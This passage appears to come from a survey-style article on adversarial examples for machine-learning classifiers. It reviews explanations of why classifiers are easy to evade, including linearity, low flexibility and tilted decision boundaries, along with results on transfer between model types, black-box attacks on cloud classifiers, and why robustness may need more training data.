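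Masking can also mislead a tester who looks only for the smallest change that causes an error. According to Biggio and Roli, Carlini and Wagner broke several defences with attacks that, like the 2013 attack, aimed for a confident error. Boosted trees have shown the same problem. In tests by Rajhans and Khawarev, they seemed robust under ZOO, which estimates slopes, but not under Square Attack, which works without estimating them.

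### How far linearity explains the weakness

Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that evade deep networks to the rational numbers, which are extremely rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every real number. They suspected that the networks' extreme nonlinearity caused the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues instead proposed that the cause was linearity. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so many small changes to the input can add up as they do in a linear classifier.

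If this is right, linear classifiers should fail too, while models that respond strongly only near particular points should resist. Goodfellow and colleagues tested both predictions on MNIST, changing each pixel by a quarter of its range:

| Model | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (logistic regression for several classes) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
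| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The linear model failed as predicted. The RBF network still mislabelled more than half of the altered images, but its confidence was low, compared with an average of 60.6% on unaltered images. This difference helps a system that can refuse uncertain inputs, but not a filter that acts on the label alone.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* blames low flexibility instead. On this account, a classifier too simple for its task has to rely on weak clues. The paper compares SVMs trained to distinguish 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1:

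| SVM | Test error | Average L2 distance found | Random noise tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 | 2.15 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 |
| RBF, wide kernel | 1.1% | 0.16 | not measured |
| RBF, narrow kernel | 0.5% | 0.32 | not measured |

For comparison, the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72. The more flexible SVMs were generally more accurate and harder to evade. However, the evasion distances came from a gradient search, which often stalls on narrow RBF kernels, so the figure of 0.32 may be too high.

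The noise figures agree with the paper's theorem for linear classifiers. With 784 pixels and a 1% chance of a changed label, the theorem gives a ratio of random to chosen changes between about 9 and 19, and the measured ratio was 12.

The paper also proves limits on the average evasion distance. For a linear classifier with equally common classes and no constant term, the distance is at most

½ ‖difference between the class averages‖ + 2MR

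where R is the error rate and M is the greatest length of any input. In the SVM test M is 1, so an error rate of 7% adds 0.14 to the limit. That is already more than the 0.08 measured, so the theorem does not by itself account for this SVM's weakness.

For a quadratic classifier, the limit depends on how the average products of feature pairs differ between the classes. In the earlier example of vertical and horizontal lines on four pixels, the linear limit shrinks to zero as the classes approach equal brightness. The quadratic limit stays near 2, while the paper's quadratic classifier achieves 0.71. A high limit allows for a robust classifier but does not guarantee that one exists.

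Tree ensembles do not fit either explanation well. Kantchelian and colleagues pointed out that boosted trees are extremely nonlinear, yet were even easier to evade than a neural network in their 2016 benchmark. The evidence that the trees were easier to evade than logistic regression is firmer. These results are consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that linear behaviour is enough to cause the weakness, but they contradict the hope that more nonlinear or flexible models will be more robust.

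A model that can represent a robust function may not learn one if its training does not reward robustness. A tree could place its thresholds far from the data, but ordinary training does not reward this. When Chen and colleagues changed how trees choose their splits, their digit classifier became much harder to evade with almost no loss of accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly argued that deep networks can represent resistant functions but do not learn them from standard training.

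### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin objected that linear classifiers and deep networks fail in different ways. The changes that fool a linear digit classifier are visible and follow the shapes of the digits, while those that fool a deep photograph classifier look like faint random noise.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed that real data fill only a thin slice of the input space. A boundary can separate the classes well within the slice but tilt so far that a small step out of the slice crosses it. Suppose feature 1 averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.2, while feature 2 averages 0 in both, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of x₁ and the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ each classify more than 99.99% of inputs correctly. A typical input is at an L2 distance of 1 from the first boundary but only 0.1 from the second. To cross the second,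 the attacker mainly changes feature 2, which carries no information about the class.

Tanay and Griffin measure the lean by the angle between the learned weights and the line joining the class averages. In the example, this angle is zero for the first score and 84 degrees for the second. They found that a strong penalty on the weights keeps an SVM's boundary fairly upright, while a weak one lets it lean to fit the last few training examples. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training a deep network on attacked images also removes this lean.

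Many networks are made of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation by counting how many pieces straight lines through the input space cross. Lines in the fast gradient direction crossed significantly more pieces than lines in random directions, and the paper concludes that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. This result rules out the strict version of the explanation, in which an image and its altered copy share one piece. It is weaker evidence against an approximate version, because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes. When Goodfellow and colleagues gradually increased the size of a change to an input, the network's scores followed long, nearly straight stretches.

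### Transfer between kinds of classifier

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues attacked each classifier through a surrogate of the same type. Papernot and colleagues tested whether altered images also carry over between types. They trained a deep network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST, and added a majority vote of all five. Their main rates were:

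| Images altered to fool | Tested on | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression trained on other images | over 94% |
| Deep network | Deep network trained on other images | at least 49% |
| Logistic regression | Linear SVM | 91.43% |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42% |
| Logistic regression | Vote of all five | 44.14% |
| Each of the five in turn | Decision tree | 47.20% to 89.29% |
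| Each of the five in turn | Deep network | 0.82% to 38.27% |

Some of these results are less surprising than they look. Logistic regression and a linear SVM trained on the same digits should learn similar weights, so a change that fools one should usually fool the other. The rates also include images that the target would have mislabelled anyway. The changes made with the network, logistic regression and the SVM had an average L1 size of 11.5%, while those made with the tree averaged only 1.05% and so had less chance of fooling other models. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) criticises the early transfer studies for neglecting such differences between attacks.

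Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples transfer because networks resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. They altered images to fool a maxout network and gave them to two other models. When both the maxout network and the other model were wrong, softmax regression chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and an RBF network 54.3%. With ten digits, even the lower figure is far above chance, so linearity seems to be a large part of the cause but not all of it. The deep network's low rates in the table also suggest that it differed considerably from the linear models.

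Transfer made attacks on unfamiliar systems much easier. Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing what kind of model either company used. They sent 800 queries to each and trained a logistic regression surrogate on the labels. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of the images altered to fool the surrogate, and Google's mislabelled 88.94%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that such changes can even transfer between networks with different tasks, such as outlining the objects in an image and detecting them.

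### Linear models as a theory of deep ones

Linear models remain useful for studying deep networks because researchers can calculate their accuracy under attack exactly. In the earlier example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, the weak features improved ordinary accuracy, but an attacker could reverse them all with small changes. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes a later theory that attributes the weakness of deep networks to similar features, which predict the label but stop doing so under attack. According to that theory, training a network not to use these features reduces its ordinary accuracy to some extent.

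A linear model can also show why robustness may require more training data. Suppose each of 10,000 independent features averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. The classifier estimates each weight by averaging the feature over the training examples, reversing the sign for the second class. An attacker can change each feature by 0.05. The accuracy formula for linear classifiers then gives approximately:

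| Training examples | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

With ten examples, the error in a typical weight is about three times the weight's correct value. On ordinary inputs, these errors mostly cancel across the 10,000 features. Under attack they add up, because the attacker chooses the direction of each change to match the learned weight, even when that weight is wrong.

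The example shows that a model can have enough data to be accurate long before it has enough to be robust, and that an ordinary test set would not reveal the difference. The percentages do not carry over to a deep network, which learns its features as well as its weights.
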